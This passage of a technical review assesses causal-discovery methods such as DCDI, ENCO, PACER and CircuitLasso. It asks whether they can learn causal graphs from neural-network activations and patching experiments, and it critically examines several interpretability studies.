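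Their own method, SDCD, penalises the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. A graph is acyclic exactly when all the eigenvalues are zero. The penalty is |ab| for the two-node cycle and 0.5 for the ten-node cycle. Doubling every entry of M doubles the penalty, however long the cycles are. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of nodes, compared with the cube for the other two.

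SDCD first predicts each node from all the others, ignoring cycles, and discards arrows with little predictive value. It then fits the remaining arrows with the spectral penalty. Given unlimited data and faithfulness, the first stage keeps each node's parents, its children and its children's other parents, so it loses no true arrow. Nazaret and colleagues ran SDCD on 4,000 variables in under 2 hours 45 minutes. It did worse than an earlier method, DCDI, on ten-node graphs with 40 of the 45 possible arrows. Nazaret and colleagues consider graphs this dense unrealistic, but a transformer's full wiring is denser.

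### DCDI: neural networks and known targets

Brouillard and colleagues developed DCDI to handle interventions and nonlinear relationships. When the targets are known, it has three main parts:

- Each possible arrow has a learned probability. At every training step, DCDI draws a graph by including each arrow with its current probability.
- Each node has a neural network that takes the node's parents in the drawn graph as input, with all other inputs set to zero. The network outputs the parameters of a probability density for the node, such as a Gaussian's mean and variance.
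- In an experiment that targets a node, that node gets a separate density. Every other node keeps the density it has in the unmodified data.

DCDI's score is the expected log-likelihood over all experiments, minus λ times the expected number of arrows. It favours graphs in which each node responds to its parents in the same way across all experiments that do not intervene on that node. Under a perfect intervention, DCDI drops the target's density from the score, as Gu and colleagues do. To exclude cycles, it applies the NOTEARS function to the matrix of arrow probabilities.

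Brouillard and colleagues prove that, for a small enough positive λ, every graph with the best possible score belongs to the true graph's interventional equivalence class. No method can narrow the answer further with the same targets unless it makes additional assumptions about the distributions. With unmodified runs and a separate experiment on each node, only the true graph is left. The theorem assumes unlimited data and no hidden common causes, as well as four more specific conditions:

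- The model can represent the true distributions exactly.
- Faithfulness holds in the unmodified data, and every intervention changes all the distributions that the graph allows it to change.
- The model gives every possible value a positive density.
- The true distributions have finite entropy, a technical condition that keeps the scores finite.

The second condition can fail even when an intervention has a large effect. In one of their examples, X is a fair coin flip, and Y equals 1 with probability 1/4 when X is 0 and 3/4 when X is 1. An imperfect intervention on Y swaps the two probabilities. This reverses Y's response to X, but Y still equals 1 half the time, so its overall distribution does not change.

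The first and third conditions together exclude deterministic nodes. If a node's parents determine its value, the true model gives every other value probability zero, and a model with positive densities can't match that exactly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a graph that contains all of an activation's inputs.

Gu and colleagues' theorem was about coefficients, so this one goes further by guaranteeing the right arrows, but it assumes faithfulness. It applies to the best-scoring graph, which DCDI may not find. The problem is non-convex, and Brouillard and colleagues expect the optimiser to reach only a stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

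### ENCO: orientation from interventions

Lippe and colleagues' method, ENCO, has no acyclicity constraint. It splits each arrow's probability into two factors:

P(i → j) = σ(γᵢⱼ) · σ(θᵢⱼ), with θⱼᵢ = −θᵢⱼ

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter γ represents whether an arrow exists and θ represents its direction. Because σ(θᵢⱼ) and σ(θⱼᵢ) add up to 1, the final graph can't contain both i → j and j → i.

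Training alternates between two stages. In the first, a neural network for each node learns from observational data to predict that node from varying sets of possible parents. For a categorical node, a softmax gives a probability for each level, as in the multi-logit model. In the second, ENCO samples graphs and tests the learned predictions on interventional data. If including i → j improves the log-likelihood of j by more than a sparsity threshold, γᵢⱼ rises; otherwise it falls. When the experimenter can intervene on every node, ENCO updates θᵢⱼ only from interventions on i or j.

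The earlier example, in which A is a fair coin flip and B copies it with probability 0.9, shows how this orients an arrow. When the experimenter sets A at random, the arrow A → B improves the log-likelihood of B by 0.37 per row. When the experimenter sets B at random, A is unaffected, but the predictor learned from unmodified data still gives a match probability 0.9. The arrow B → A therefore worsens the log-likelihood of A by 0.51 per row. Both results move θ towards A → B. Resample ablation is a natural form of patching for this method because it varies the node's value.

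ENCO provably converges to the true graph if the data include interventions on every node, there are no hidden common causes and the networks learn the conditional distributions accurately. The proof also requires that a node's ancestors help to predict it under interventions, and that each true parent provides information about its child that the other nodes don't. With limited data, loops of three or more nodes can still appear. Lippe and colleagues remove them by finding the node order that best agrees with the learned directions and keeping only the arrows that follow it.

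The experiments tested the method on categorical graphs with 25 nodes, using 5,000 rows of data without interventions and 200 rows per intervention. The table gives the average SHD for five of the six graph types tested.

| Graph | True arrows | GIES | DCDI | ENCO | ENCO, loops removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24 | 17.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Chain with two-step links | 47 | 33.6 | 16.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
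| One node with 24 parents | 24 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random | about 90 | 57.5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Every pair connected | 300 | 216.5 | 21.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

GIES assumes linear Gaussian data, so its poor results are unsurprising. The comparison with DCDI is more informative, because it and ENCO used the same neural network set-up. ENCO also scaled to larger graphs, averaging 0.2 errors on random graphs with 1,000 nodes in under nine hours, while DCDI ran out of memory. These results depend on intervening on many nodes. When the experimenter intervened on only four of the 25 nodes, ENCO's error on chains rose from 0.0 to 10.6, even with loops removed.

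In an appendix, Lippe and colleagues tested ENCO on deterministic nodes, which DCDI's theorem excludes. They built ten random graphs in which every node with children was a fixed function of its parents, with at most three parents per node. ENCO averaged 1.4 errors, against 20.6 for SDI, an earlier gradient-based method. In another test, X₂ was an exact copy of X₁ and both were parents of X₃. Unmodified data can't separate the two parents' contributions, but setting X₂ independently breaks the copy, and ENCO recovered all three arrows. Lippe and colleagues call this an example of cancelling paths, but the parents duplicate each other and have no opposing effects. If the effects cancelled exactly, an ancestor alone would not help to predict its descendant, and the convergence theorem would not apply.

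ENCO can also detect some hidden common causes. If a hidden variable drives both i and j, an arrow between them helps prediction in most experiments but hurts it when the experimenter sets i or j. With 200 rows per intervention, ENCO found 92% of the hidden causes, and 84% of those it reported were real. With 10,000 rows, it found 97% and reported no false ones. Each hidden variable in this test affected exactly two nodes with no arrow between them, whereas a component omitted from a transformer graph would often affect many nodes.

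### PACER: acyclic from the start

DCDI and ENCO both consider cyclic graphs during training. PACER, which Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, introduced, never does. It draws an order of the nodes, then draws arrows that follow that order. Each node has a learned score θᵢ. PACER fills the order one position at a time, choosing among the remaining nodes with probabilities proportional to exp(θᵢ). Each possible arrow also has its own probability pᵢⱼ, which gives

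P(i → j) = pᵢⱼ · exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The scores and probabilities shift towards graphs that fit better than the average draw. When the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, PACER can compute the expected score exactly without drawing any graphs.

Viñas Torné and colleagues report simulations with up to 1,000 nodes. With 300 nodes, PACER took about half an hour, while SDCD exceeded their six-hour limit. Nazaret and colleagues, however, ran SDCD on 4,000 variables, which suggests that hardware or settings explain part of the gap. PACER is fast but can be less accurate than DCDI. On linear graphs with 20 nodes and about 80 arrows, its average SHD was 42.5, compared with 21.0 for DCDI. On sparse 20-node graphs, the two were close.

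The largest tests on real data used genetic perturbation experiments. CausalBench has data from two human cell lines, and its Wasserstein metric measures how well a graph accounts for the shifts that interventions cause. A version of PACER had the highest score on one cell line, 0.213 against 0.194 for the best competitor. On the other, it matched DCDI's score of 0.183 in under a minute, while DCDI took almost six hours, though SDCD scored slightly higher at 0.186. On a second metric, the rate of missed interactions, a trivial baseline that sorts genes by variance and then runs regressions had the lowest rate on both cell lines, ahead of every version of PACER.

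In a third experiment, with almost 1,000 genes and 248 perturbations, PACER predicted the results of unseen interventions better than the three alternatives tested. It was also over 300 times faster on average than DCDFG, a version of DCDI for large graphs. The true graph for these data is unknown, so the test can't show whether individual arrows are right.

The cell-signalling data are a more direct check. With interventions, PACER found 10 of the consensus network's 17 arrows and predicted 14 that are not in it, for an SHD of 19. It had the best balance of correct and false arrows among the seven methods that used interventions, but all seven had a higher SHD than an empty graph, which would have an SHD of 17.

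PACER's best CausalBench scores came from versions in which only genes known to regulate others could have outgoing arrows. The same kind of restriction could rule out arrows from later to earlier layers of a neural network. Ruling out all of those arrows, and any between components that run in parallel, would make cycles impossible. The acyclicity penalties would then have no effect, and the search would only have to choose which of the permitted arrows to keep.

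### Variable scale and local optima

The trivial baseline on CausalBench, sortnregress, comes from Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald's *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). In many simulations, each node adds fresh noise to what it receives from its parents, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. Reisach and colleagues call the extent of this pattern varsortability. Sortnregress uses this pattern by sorting the nodes by variance and regressing each one on those before it. Nazaret and colleagues found that NOTEARS did about as well as sortnregress on their simulated data, which they say confirms the 2021 result.

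The earlier example, where X has variance 1 and Y is X plus noise of variance 1, shows why NOTEARS is vulnerable to changes of units. If we ignore the penalty on weights, X → Y leaves a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 and Y → X leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so NOTEARS chooses the true direction. If the researcher records X in units ten times smaller, its variance becomes 100. The totals become 101 for X → Y and 52 for Y → X, so NOTEARS reverses the arrow. Rescaling both variables to variance 1 produces a tie, which is the right answer for observational data.

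Viñas Torné and colleagues respond by standardising simulated data, and Nazaret and colleagues by including sortnregress in comparisons. These steps make benchmarks fairer but don't help NOTEARS find the direction of an arrow. Interventions do help, because they provide evidence about direction that doesn't depend on units. Units matter in practice for SAE features because their scale is partly a convention. Doubling a feature's activation and halving its direction vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The computation order would prevent reversed arrows between layers, but a cutoff on regression weights could still keep or drop an arrow depending on the scale. Categorical levels avoid this problem because they have no units.

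More data doesn't necessarily solve non-convexity. When Lippe and colleagues supplied 100,000 rows without interventions and 10,000 per intervention, DCDI still averaged between 1.2 and 4.0 errors on five of the six graph types, including wrongly oriented arrows. ENCO averaged at most 0.3. They address non-convexity with ENCO's convergence theorem, which rules out bad local optima when its conditions hold. PACER has no comparable guarantee, and Viñas Torné and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence of its sampling-based gradient method isn't fully understood for large graphs.

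### Support for categorical nodes

Of these methods, only ENCO was designed and tested mainly for categorical data, and a researcher could use it on binned activations unchanged. DCDI's proofs also hold for discrete distributions, but Brouillard and colleagues ran it with continuous densities, and Lippe and colleagues adapted DCDI to categorical nodes for their comparison. PACER allows any likelihood in principle, but its experiments use continuous data or gene counts. SDCD was tested with a Gaussian model for every node, so it would also need a different output distribution for binned activations.

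## The case for fitting a graph to recorded activations

The architecture already gives a network's full wiring, and a patch shows directly what one component does on one prompt, but thousands of separate patches don't describe the network as a whole. The main argument for fitting a graph to all of them at once is that it would summarise the network's behaviour over many inputs, use each run as evidence about many components, and predict the results of interventions that nobody has run.

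Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, accept that a network's neurons and weights already form a correct causal model, but argue that this model explains very little. A user might want to know whether a pedestrian's head mattered to the classifier, but no single neuron represents the head. Patching neurons one by one doesn't solve this because, as Bleher observes, it links each neuron to everything downstream.

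Pooling also lets each run contribute to more than one estimate. Suppose a researcher can run a network 1,000 times to study 100 components. Ablating one component at a time allows ten runs for each. If the researcher instead ablates every component independently with probability 0.1, each one is ablated in about 100 runs. A regression can then separate the effects, provided they are roughly additive. In a graph, each run also helps fit the model of every node that the researcher did not set.

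A researcher can use the graph's factorisation to predict the results of new interventions, because a perfect intervention replaces only the factors of the nodes it sets. With 20 binary nodes, each of which can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, there are about 3.5 billion possible experiments. But if no node has more than three parents, each node's probability table has at most eight rows, so the whole graph has at most 160. Correct estimates of those rows are enough to work out the result of any of the experiments.

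The fit needs data on every combination of parent values. If either A or B is enough to keep C on, and both are on for every prompt, ablating one at a time never shows what C does when both are off, so the fitted model's prediction for that case is only a guess. Ablating each independently with probability 0.1 turns both off in about 1% of runs, which supplies the missing data. With three interchangeable parents, all three are off in only 0.1% of runs.

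### Predicting new combinations of ablations

The best evidence that such predictions can work comes from predictive models that don't use a graph. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) studied a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters. In each of 100,000 trials per test image, they zeroed the weights of a random 5% of the filters and recorded how far the right answer's score exceeded the highest score for a wrong answer. They then fitted a linear regression that gives each filter a fixed contribution to this difference.

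On new random sets of filters, the regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true results, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. Adding up the effects of single-filter ablations, which Shah and colleagues liken to activation patching, gave a correlation of 0.34. Part of the gain probably comes from fitting the regression under the test conditions, with over 1,000 other filters ablated. On a smaller network, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from 10% to 15%.

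Assigning each component a fixed contribution fails when components compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2 small in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The model had to complete a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once. The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads with those from prompts without a repeated name, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name.

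| Heads replaced | Drop in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of a known circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads, if the effects added up | 6.19 |
| All 144 heads, measured | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing the circuit alone. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is replaced. Patching one head at a time can't reveal this, which is a reason to run joint experiments. A fitted model would have to learn a lot, because the 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and compensation can involve larger groups.

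Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fitted a model that includes interactions between attention heads. They zeroed random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions, and trained decision trees to predict that accuracy. They studied three neighbouring layers (96 heads) at a time. Llama answered more accurately after pruning when they used the trees to choose which heads to remove than when they used a lasso without interactions.

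They also found that interactions between heads in the same layer became much more important in deeper layers. An interaction here means only that the heads' combined effect on the answer differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is not an arrow in the graph, because heads in the same layer run in parallel.

For some purposes a researcher can ignore interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a linear method for finding the heads that matter most for a task. This 2026 paper compares it with ProxySPEX on mathematical word problems, by removing the five heads that each method ranks highest. The linear method did about as well with 300 runs over all 1,024 heads as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs over 96 heads. (ProxySPEX normally gets a budget of 5,000 runs.)

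Some interactions may also be easier to learn than others. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a system that intervenes on itself, fits a model to predict the effects, and then tests the model on interventions the system has not yet carried out. The model recovered redundancy well but did not reliably recover cases where components have an effect only in combination.

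The regressions and decision trees in these ablation studies predict only the network's output and don't represent which components affect which others. A graph would also predict the internal nodes, but good results from models without arrows don't show that learned arrows would be right.

### An early precedent in image classifiers

Harradon and colleagues built something close to the full proposal in 2018. They worked with convolutional image classifiers, including a VGG16 network that detects pedestrians. Their procedure had four steps:

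1. They trained autoencoders at several depths of the classifier. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a set of small images, one per concept, and then reconstructs the activations. The training loss put far more weight on preserving the classifier's output than on exact reconstruction.
2. They ran the classifier with the autoencoders inserted. In each run, they set every concept's image to zero independently with probability 0.1, and let the change spread to later layers.
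3. They averaged each concept's image into a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins, which discards most of the variation.
4. They fitted a Bayesian network, which is a DAG with a probability distribution for each node given its parents.

They intervened on concepts because editing neurons directly can produce combinations of activations that no image would cause. Because the decoder has learned how activations vary together, they expected it to turn an edited concept into more natural activations, but they report no test of this. A concept that appears in a layer for very few images might still be hard to remove cleanly when it does appear.

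Harradon and colleagues did intervene on the network, but they did not learn the graph's arrows. They made every concept at one depth a parent of every concept at the next, with no arrows that skip a depth. This follows the architecture of VGG16, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output. It would be wrong for a transformer, whose residual stream carries information past any layer. Even in VGG16, averaging and binning remove detail from the concepts in between, so an earlier concept may still help to predict a later one.

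Connecting every node to the next level also makes the probability tables very large. A full table for a binary node with 20 binary parents has more than a million rows. Harradon and colleagues expected richer concepts to make the graph even larger, and suggested structure learning as future work to make it sparser.

Harradon and colleagues used the fitted network to rank concepts by expected causal effect. A concept's expected causal effect is the change in the output's probability when the user sets the concept to one of its levels, averaged over the levels according to how likely they are. In the pedestrian detector, the highest value was 0.175. A concept that traces a person's outline scored 0.097, and one that responds to feet scored about 0.0007. They suggest that visible feet may have little effect on the classification.

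This is plausible, but the figures come from the Bayesian network. Harradon and colleagues do not report zeroing the feet concept in VGG16 and comparing the change with the Bayesian network's prediction, although their set-up allowed it. They also do not report predictions for held-out combinations of concepts. A low score could therefore mean that the feet concept doesn't affect VGG16's output, or that the binned model fails to capture its effect.

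### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, learned the graph's arrows. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 examples from each of three reasoning benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA). For each example, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 of 24 into one vector. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on each example.

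The graph for each benchmark covers the 64 features that were active most often. Meherab and colleagues modelled each feature as a weighted sum of the others, with penalties on the sizes of the weights and on cycles. The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

The Causal Fidelity Score, introduced to evaluate the graphs, compares the effects of removing 20 features with many outgoing arrows to those of removing 20 random features. A score of 1 means the effects are the same.

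| How the features were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Largest activations | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

There are three reasons to doubt the finding that the graph picks out features with more than five times the influence of a random feature.

The most serious problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. Each is a function of the same residual-stream vector, so none is computed from another within a forward pass. If a researcher changed one feature at layer 12, the others at that layer would not change, apart from any overlap the SAE creates. The correct graph of direct influences between them is therefore empty, and a learned graph with 226 arrows has an SHD of 226. The features can still predict each other, because the input and earlier layers drive them all. Exactly 13 features must be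 active, which adds further dependence because one can enter the active set only if another leaves it.

Meherab and colleagues also fitted the graph to purely observational data, collected without patching GPT-2. The direction of an arrow therefore depends on the linear model's assumptions and, as with NOTEARS, can change when the features are rescaled.

The acyclicity penalty does not make up for this. The final graphs have an h of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which Meherab and colleagues call effectively zero. But two features that point at each other with weights of 0.15 would produce the same value, and any weight above 0.01 counts as an arrow in the score, so the graphs could still contain cycles.

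Finally, the score measures the fitted model rather than the network. To find the effect of feature i, Meherab and colleagues set its recorded activations to zero in the linear model and add up the changes in the predictions for the features it points to. They average this over those features. Because the model is linear and activations are never negative, the result simplifies to

effect of i = (average weight of i's outgoing arrows) × (total activation of i)

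Both factors were available before the supposed intervention, and the calculation never re-runs GPT-2. The score would be the same if the weights described only chance correlations in the 300 examples used for both fitting and evaluation.

The comparison also favours the graph. Features chosen for their many outgoing arrows will normally have at least one, while a random feature may have none. The random feature's effect is then zero, so the formula divides by a minimum value of 0.001 and the ratio can easily reach its cap of 10. If four in ten random features had no outgoing arrows, those pairs alone could add 4 points to the average. A large ratio against a feature with no arrows is not evidence of influence in GPT-2, yet Meherab and colleagues conclude that the reported score is a lower bound because many ratios reach the cap.

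The same problem affects their other findings. The score fell to about 4.2 when they removed the acyclicity penalty. They take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order, but a score computed from the fitted weights can't establish that. They attribute the highest score, 5.77 on LogiQA, to the benchmark's cleaner deductive structure, but their plot shows almost no words in the LogiQA prompts, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only those prompts, it had very little to reason about.

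Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are highly nonlinear, that reasoning probably spans many layers, and that they tested only one network. They also acknowledge that their baselines are simplified. The variance ranking stands in for ROME, a method that traces facts by corrupting and restoring activations, but it leaves out the tracing. They recommend treating the graphs as partial evidence. Using features from several layers would at least allow real causal arrows between features, and patching one feature while recording later ones would test those arrows.

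### Learning arrows from binary features

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoided the single-layer problem. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates an image by removing noise over many steps. They trained SAEs on its activations at steps 899, 500 and 100, where higher numbers mean more noise. For each of 10,000 samples, they marked a feature as 1 if it was among the most active at that step and 0 otherwise. They then used the PC algorithm to search for arrows between features at different steps.

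The resulting graphs are easy to read. In one, a feature for a cat's whole face at step 899 connects to a feature for the centre of the face at step 500, and to features for the eyes and mouth at step 100. Steering the whole-face feature changed the cat's facial structure and fur, while steering the eye feature changed only the eyes. Kong and colleagues also removed the most active feature at each step and generated images from 10,000 captions. Removing it at step 899 changed the images by 0.220 on a standard measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.002 at step 100.

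These interventions support the claim that earlier steps handle broader features. They don't test the graph's arrows, because Kong and colleagues learned the graph from unmodified runs and steered the model afterwards. To test an arrow from face to eyes, they would need to change the face feature at step 899 and check whether the eye feature at step 100 changes.

Kong and colleagues' graph is better read as a description of how concepts fit together in images, and its arrows may not be meant to describe the network's computation. In their theory, a whole is an effect of its parts, as a bicycle is an effect of its wheels and frame being in the right places. Stable Diffusion computes in the opposite order, from the broad layout to the details. Changing an eye feature at step 100 can't affect a face feature at step 899, because step 899 is already over by then.

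No published study appears to patch a network and learn causal arrows from its binned activations. Harradon and colleagues used binned data from real interventions, but they set the arrows by hand rather than learning them. Kong and colleagues learned arrows from binary data without interventions. Yin and colleagues also used only unmodified runs, and their linear model imposes the computation order. They describe the continuous approach to causal discovery as "largely unexplored" for circuits.

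Applying the design of the ENCO experiments to 64 binned features would take 17,800 runs of the network, fewer than a fifth of the ablations that Shah and colleagues ran for a single image, so the amount of computation does not explain the gap. Testing the fitted graph on held-out combinations of patches would then show whether it predicts their effects better than a regression without arrows.

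## The case for regression along the computation order

Much of the difficulty in structure learning comes from not knowing the order of the nodes. The cycle checks in the penalised-likelihood method, the acyclicity penalty in NOTEARS and the direction parameters in ENCO exist because an arrow might point either way. In a transformer, the computation order determines the direction, so the only remaining task is to choose each node's parents from the nodes before it, which is an ordinary regression problem.

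### What a known order buys

Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, worked this out for linear models, where each node is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. Let A be the matrix of weights, with the nodes in order. The likelihood normally contains the determinant of I − A, which ties all the weights together. When arrows only run forwards, A has nonzero entries only below the diagonal and the determinant is 1 whatever the weights are. With the variables scaled to equal noise variance, the likelihood then splits into one term per node. For node i, the method minimises

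(1/n) ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ |Aᵢⱼ|

where both sums run over the nodes j that come before i. With 100 nodes, this means 99 separate lasso regressions. Each is convex, so there are no bad local optima of the kind that trap DCDI, and a computer can run them all in parallel. The total cost grows with n times the square of the number of nodes, the same rate as computing the covariance matrix.

Even when the order is known, the lasso may pick the wrong parent if two earlier nodes are strongly correlated. Shojaie and Michailidis proved that the plain lasso, where every wᵢⱼ is 1, recovers the true graph only under stringent conditions. The adaptive lasso works under milder conditions. It runs the lasso once, then runs it again with a heavier penalty on arrows that came out weak. With the simplest setting, an arrow whose first estimate was 0.1 gets ten times the normal penalty in the second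 run.

Sometimes a researcher knows the order of the layers but not the order within each layer. Shojaie and Chen (2024) show in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings* that two obvious regressions then go wrong. Suppose X₁ is in the first layer, and Y₁ and Y₂ are in the second.

- Regressing each Y only on the first layer fails if X₁ → Y₁ → Y₂. It adds a false arrow from X₁ to Y₂, because Y₁ is missing from the regression.
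- Including the other Ys as predictors fails if X₁ → Y₁ ← Y₂. Holding a shared child fixed makes its parents dependent, so this regression also adds a false arrow from X₁ to Y₂.

Both regressions are valid when there are no arrows within the second layer, as with attention heads in the same layer or SAE features that read the same vector. The attention module and the MLP of one layer run in sequence, so they count as separate steps. Features in the same layer can still share variation that the earlier nodes don't explain, such as the effects of components left out of the graph. Leaving a feature's same-layer neighbours out of its regression is therefore safer, because holding them fixed could create the second kind of false arrow.

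### Penalised regression against full tables

The method for categorical nodes simplifies in the same way. When the order is given, Gu and colleagues skip the outer sweeps over pairs of nodes and run only the inner loop, which fits one penalised multi-logit regression for each node after the first. This removes the only part of the algorithm that lacks a convergence guarantee.

Gu and colleagues compared this version with K2, the full-table method. K2 allowed at most four parents per node, and they chose λ to give about as many arrows as K2 predicted. For each of eight standard networks, they simulated 20 data sets of 250 unmodified rows from full tables, which should favour K2.

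| Network | Nodes | True arrows | SHD, multi-logit | SHD, K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asia | 8 | 8 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| sachs | 11 | 17 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| child | 20 | 25 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| insurance | 27 | 52 | 53.2 | 60.0 |
| alarm | 37 | 46 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
| hailfinder | 56 | 66 | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| hepar2 | 70 | 123 | 194.5 | 204.8 |
| pigs | 441 | 592 | 343.5 | 547.4 |

K2 performs better on asia and hailfinder. In asia, every node is binary and has at most two parents, so a full table has at most four free probabilities and the multi-logit model saves almost no parameters. That can't explain the result on hailfinder, where some nodes have many levels, and Gu and colleagues don't give a reason for it.

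An empty graph has an SHD equal to the number of true arrows. Even with the true order, the multi-logit method did worse than this on insurance, hailfinder and hepar2, and about as well on alarm. A known order rules out reversed arrows, but 250 rows were often too few to show which of the permitted arrows exist. Matching K2's number of arrows probably made the results worse. On hepar2, each method predicted roughly 140 arrows, and at least three-quarters of them were false. A stronger penalty would have removed many of the false arrows. A researcher studying a neural network can also collect far more than 250 rows.

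### CircuitLasso

Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso applies known-order regression to language models. It records activations at L locations, such as the outputs of attention modules and MLPs, and averages each one over the token positions in a prompt, which gives a vector of d numbers per location. It then uses lasso regression to predict each number from all the numbers at earlier locations. In matrix form, the weights consist of d × d blocks, one for each pair of locations, and the blocks that would let a later location influence an earlier one are fixed at zero. The method uses neither an acyclicity penalty nor patching.

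The method was tested on InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits. The tests covered 16 synthetic tasks and the indirect-object task, the name-completion task from the earlier GPT-2 small example. The method was compared with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and with a refinement called EAP-ig.

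| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 tasks | False arrows, synthetic tasks | Missed arrows, synthetic tasks | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 33.7 s |

CircuitLasso had the same SHD as EAP-ig on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks and was within 1 on the other five. Yin and colleagues call this comparable accuracy, not statistical equivalence. A nonlinear version had the lowest mean SHD, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

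CircuitLasso's parity with EAP-ig is a modest result, because neither method found most of the arrows. The synthetic circuits have an average of 3.3 true arrows, so an empty graph would have a mean SHD of 3.3, compared with about 2.35 for CircuitLasso and about 2.2 for EAP-ig. CircuitLasso found 40% of a circuit's arrows on average, compared with 49% for EAP-ig, and it found none on four tasks. About 81% of its errors were missed arrows, and it predicted no false arrows on 14 of the 16 tasks.

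The indirect-object task is the only one of the 17 that isn't synthetic. Its SHD, inferred from the averages, is about 16 for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig and about 12 for EAP. One task isn't enough to show which method is better on realistic circuits, but this result is a reason not to rely on the synthetic average alone.

CircuitLasso's speed advantage over EAP-ig also shrinks as the graph grows. Its running time increases roughly with the square of the number of locations, because every pair needs its own block of weights. Most of EAP-ig's running time goes to extra passes through the network, and that time hardly changes with the number of locations. Splitting each attention module into separate heads would add locations and therefore reduce CircuitLasso's advantage.

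### Spurious arrows between features

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. They predicted each feature from the features one layer earlier, then traced arrows backwards from the features that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. Some of the paths are easy to follow. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" has a counterpart in every layer from 8 to 12.

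Other arrows look wrong, such as one from a hunger-and-thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this correlation spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. Averaging over tokens makes such errors more likely, because "himself" and "hungry" contribute to the same row of data even when they are several words apart. The dataset is also small for this problem. Each layer has 32,768 features, so each regression has almost four times as many candidate parents as sentences.

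They list another arrow as apparently backwards because it runs from a layer 8 feature about eating meals to a layer 9 feature about hunger, and people usually feel hungry before they eat. The arrow may still be correct, because it is a claim about how GPT-2 computes its features, and the network could well use words about meals to detect hunger.

Yin and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that their method identifies the true causal graph, because a transformer meets the usual assumptions only approximately. For example, the residual in their regression is the part of the network's computation that a linear model can't reproduce, rather than random noise. They present the graph as a sparse summary of dependencies and warn against reading its weights as exact causal effects.

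They also argue that the lasso penalty makes the summary conservative, because it removes weak dependencies whether these come from omitted variables or small real effects. But the penalty selects arrows by strength, so a strong dependence caused by an omitted variable will remain.

A simple example shows how a false arrow can persist with unlimited data. Suppose the network carries a "-self" signal U with variance 1, which the next layer copies exactly into C. The SAE records U imperfectly as a feature A, with an independent error of variance 0.25. A hunger feature B, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.5 with U but no effect on C. Regressing C on A and B gives

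C ≈ 0.75 A + 0.125 B

B gets a positive weight because it carries information about the part of U that A doesn't capture. A penalty large enough to remove B would also remove real arrows of similar strength. If the researcher instead sets B at random, independently of the prompt, its correlation with U disappears. The regression becomes C ≈ 0.8 A, with zero weight on B.

Interventions would mainly add a way to test whether a permitted arrow is real, since the computation order already orients the arrows. The same regression could use data from resample ablations, provided that the fit for each node leaves out the rows in which the experimenter set that node, as in the penalised-likelihood method.

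Yin and colleagues tested the feature graphs, but not the individual arrows in GPT-2. They ablated features in the real network and found that their circuits did about as well as those from SHIFT, an intervention-based method. They ablated arrows only in the linear model, by setting weights to zero, which shows only how much that model relies on them. The regression that predicts grammaticality from the last layer's features was right on 72.8% of test sentences. It was still right on 69.1% with a penalty so strong that almost no weight remained, so the features at the root of these circuits explain little about grammaticality.

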